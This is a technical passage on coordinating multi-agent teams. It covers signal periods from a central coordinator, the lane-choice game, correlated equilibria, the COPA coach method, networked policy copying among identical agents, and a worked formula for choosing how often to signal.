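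With a very large $k$, the coordinator sends one signal at the start, which amounts to CTDE with an initial assignment of roles. With $k = 1$, it sends a signal at every step, but this is full central control, as described in "Building a controller that chooses every agent's action", only if each signal is itself an action, such as "move left". If two robots instead receive the goal "reach the loading dock", each still picks its own next move, and they may both enter the same narrow aisle.

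### The lane-choice game

Lee and colleagues illustrate the value of a signal with $N$ agents that each choose one of $N$ lanes. An agent alone on its lane earns the team 1 point, while each agent that shares a lane costs the team $c$. The agents are identical and see the same thing, so they all follow the same policy. Their best option is to pick every lane with probability $1/N$. An agent is then alone with probability $q$, and the team's expected reward is $W$:

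$$q = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{N-1}, \qquad W = N\,\big[q - c(1-q)\big]$$

With four agents and $c = 1$, $q$ is $0.75^3 \approx 0.422$, so the team earns $4(0.422 - 0.578) \approx -0.625$ on average. If a coordinator sends each agent to a different lane, the team earns 4.

| Agents | Chance of being alone | Reward without a signal | Reward with a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0 | 2 |
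| 4 | 42% | −0.6 | 4 |
| 10 | 39% | −2.3 | 10 |
| 100 | 37% | −26.1 | 100 |

The benefit doesn't average out in large teams. As $N$ grows, the gain per agent approaches $(1+c)(1-1/e)$, or 1.26 when $c = 1$.

The coordinator resembles the mediator in a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws a joint action from a known distribution $p$ and privately tells each agent its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent expects to gain by doing something else after hearing its recommendation. For every agent $i$, recommended action $a_i$ and alternative $a_i'$:

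$$\sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} p(a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i}) - u_i(a_i',\mathbf{a}_{-i})\big] \ge 0$$

Here $u_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff and $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ is what the others do. In the delivery robot example, where each robot prefers a different dock, each earns an average of 1.2 in the equilibrium where they choose independently at random. If a mediator tosses a coin to pick a dock and sends both robots there, each averages 2.5. Neither gains by disobeying, because its partner will be at the dock the coin selected. In the lane game with four agents and $c = 1$, an agent that ignores its instruction moves onto an occupied lane and cuts the team's reward from 4 to 0.

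A weaker version, the coarse correlated equilibrium, requires only that agents do at least as well on average by committing to follow their recommendation before they hear it. Lee and colleagues suggest it as a model for binding assignments, such as a warehouse route that is slower for one robot but relieves congestion. They use both concepts as analogies. Their agents share one reward, so the coordinator has no conflict of interest to manage. If agents have separate interests, the right to decline discussed in "Limiting the losses of agents in weak positions" matters.

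### When the right assignment keeps changing

Agents can solve the one-off lane game without a coordinator if they are numbered and agent 1 takes lane 1, agent 2 takes lane 2 and so on. Lee and colleagues accept this, so their argument depends on a second version in which the correct assignment of agents to lanes is hidden and changes every 25 steps. Four agents play for 200 steps with $c = 1$, and a coordinator that sees the assignment tells each agent its lane every $k$ steps.

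In this example, teams that received even infrequent signals outperformed the CTDE baselines. Recovery after a change took roughly as long as the signal period, and with $k$ above 25 the coordinator missed some changes. In one setting, losing the coordinator cut the total reward by 36%, from 670 to 432, as agents kept following their last instruction. The proportional loss was smaller with a larger $k$, perhaps partly because those teams had gained less from the coordinator.

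The fixed timing makes some values of $k$ look better than they are. If changes come at steps 25, 50, 75 and so on, a coordinator with $k = 25$ signals at every change, so no step uses an outdated assignment. With $k = 20$ it signals more often, yet 60 of the 200 steps use an outdated assignment. A designer who copies this test can avoid this problem by making the changes come at random times.

### How far the argument goes

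Lee and colleagues limit their claim to teams with a shared objective, a trusted coordinator and an operator who already collects data from the whole team. Many robot fleets fit this description. Under the industrial standard VDA 5050, robots report their status to a central fleet control, which assigns orders and routes, while each robot handles its own movement.

The one-off results are mathematical proofs about a small game. The results with changing assignments come from a toy example in which the coordinator is given the right answer, so they don't show how hard a coordinator would be to learn or how well it would work with faulty data. Lee and colleagues also say that CTME offers no guarantee against corrupted signals.

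The claim that training can't close the gap also holds only if agents can't detect the change themselves. An agent with memory might work out from a few collisions that the old assignment no longer applies. If the operator broadcast the new assignment to everyone, numbered agents could each look up their own lane. The team in this game needs information about the change, and a coordinator is one way to provide it.

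Liu and colleagues trained networks using COPA, a method in which a coach that sees everything sends each player a strategy every few steps, and the players act on their own partial views in between. They tested it in a resource-collection task, a rescue game and StarCraft battles, with team line-ups that didn't appear in training. COPA did as well as or better than teams whose players all saw everything but had no coach. In the rescue game, players with full views did worse than players with partial views, and players with a coach did better than either. With a rule for skipping unnecessary messages, performance stayed high even when the coach communicated only 13% of the time.

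### Learning from neighbours instead

Agents that keep learning after deployment can also improve by copying what works nearby. Benjamin and Abate (2025), in *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control*, study this for large populations of identical agents that try to raise their average reward. Each agent's reward depends on its own position and action and on how the population is spread out. Learning repeats four steps:

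1. Each agent trains its own Q-network on an estimate of the population's average reward, which it gets from nearby agents.
2. It tries its new policy for 20 steps and scores the policy by its own reward.
3. It sends its network and score to its neighbours.
4. It adopts one of the networks it received or keeps its own, with higher scores more likely to win.

Benjamin and Abate prove that letting agents copy higher-scoring policies raises returns faster, on average, than their centralised architecture, which gives every agent the updated network of one arbitrary agent, regardless of its quality. If three agents' updated policies would earn returns of 2, 4 and 9, copying one at random earns 5 on average, while copying the best earns 9. The proof assumes that the agents estimate the population's averages accurately, that the scores rank the policies correctly, that the new policies all differ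 and that the whole population settles on one of them.

The experiments used 500 agents on a 20×20 grid, with five trials for each of six games. Agents that communicated beat independent learners in every game, whatever their broadcast range. They also beat the centralised architecture in all four games that reward spreading out. Short ranges generally worked better in those games, probably because they left more variety in the population. In the two games that reward gathering, agents with ranges of up to 60% of the grid's diagonal did worse than the centralised architecture.

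When each link had a 90% chance of failing, most of the communicating populations barely changed, but the centralised one learned more slowly in the gathering game where it had previously done best.

These results are weak evidence about a global Q-network, because no controller chooses joint actions in any of the three architectures. Much of the advantage also seems to come from testing the updates before copying them, which a central learner could do too by collecting all 500 scores and distributing the best network. The messages are also large, since each network in the experiments has about 180,000 weights, whereas a coordinator may need to send only the name of a role.

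### Choosing the signal period

If a coordinator does stay on, a designer can estimate $k$ from three quantities, all measured on the actual task:

- **Cost of a signal, $C$:** what one round of instructions to the whole team costs in energy, bandwidth and computing, converted into units of reward.
- **Time between changes, $\tau$:** the average number of steps before a change makes the current instructions wrong.
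- **Loss from stale instructions, $L$:** the reward lost per step when the team follows outdated instructions. The designer can measure it by withholding new signals after a change.

If changes come at random times, the team follows stale instructions for an average of $(k-1)/2$ steps after each one. As long as $k$ is well below $\tau$, the average cost per step is about:

$$\text{cost}(k) = \frac{C}{k} + \frac{L\,(k-1)}{2\tau}, \qquad k^* = \sqrt{\frac{2C\tau}{L}}$$

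Here $k^*$ is the period with the lowest cost. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a round of signals costs 2 points, a change comes every 100 steps and stale instructions lose 4 points per step. Then $k^* = \sqrt{2 \times 2 \times 100 / 4} = 10$:

| $k$ | Signal cost per step | Loss from stale instructions per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
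| 10 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

Rough estimates are good enough because halving or doubling the period adds only 0.10 per step. If signals take three steps to arrive, the team follows stale instructions for three more steps after each change. This delay adds $4 \times 3/100 = 0.12$ per step whatever the period, bringing the total to 0.50 at $k = 10$.

The designer should then compare this total with the reward lost by having no coordinator. The coordinator is worth keeping if separate agents earn 1.5 points less per step than a team with fresh instructions, but not if they earn only 0.3 less. Before settling on a period, the designer should test it with realistic message loss and with the coordinator switched off partway through a run.

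A fixed period wastes signals when nothing has changed. Lee and colleagues suggest sending a signal when the expected loss from stale instructions exceeds the penalty for realigning. They warn against going by an instruction's age alone, because age doesn't reliably show whether the instruction is still right. In the example, with ten steps left until the next scheduled signal, stale instructions would lose 40 points. An extra signal with a penalty of 2 points is worthwhile if there is more than a 5% chance that the current instructions are wrong.
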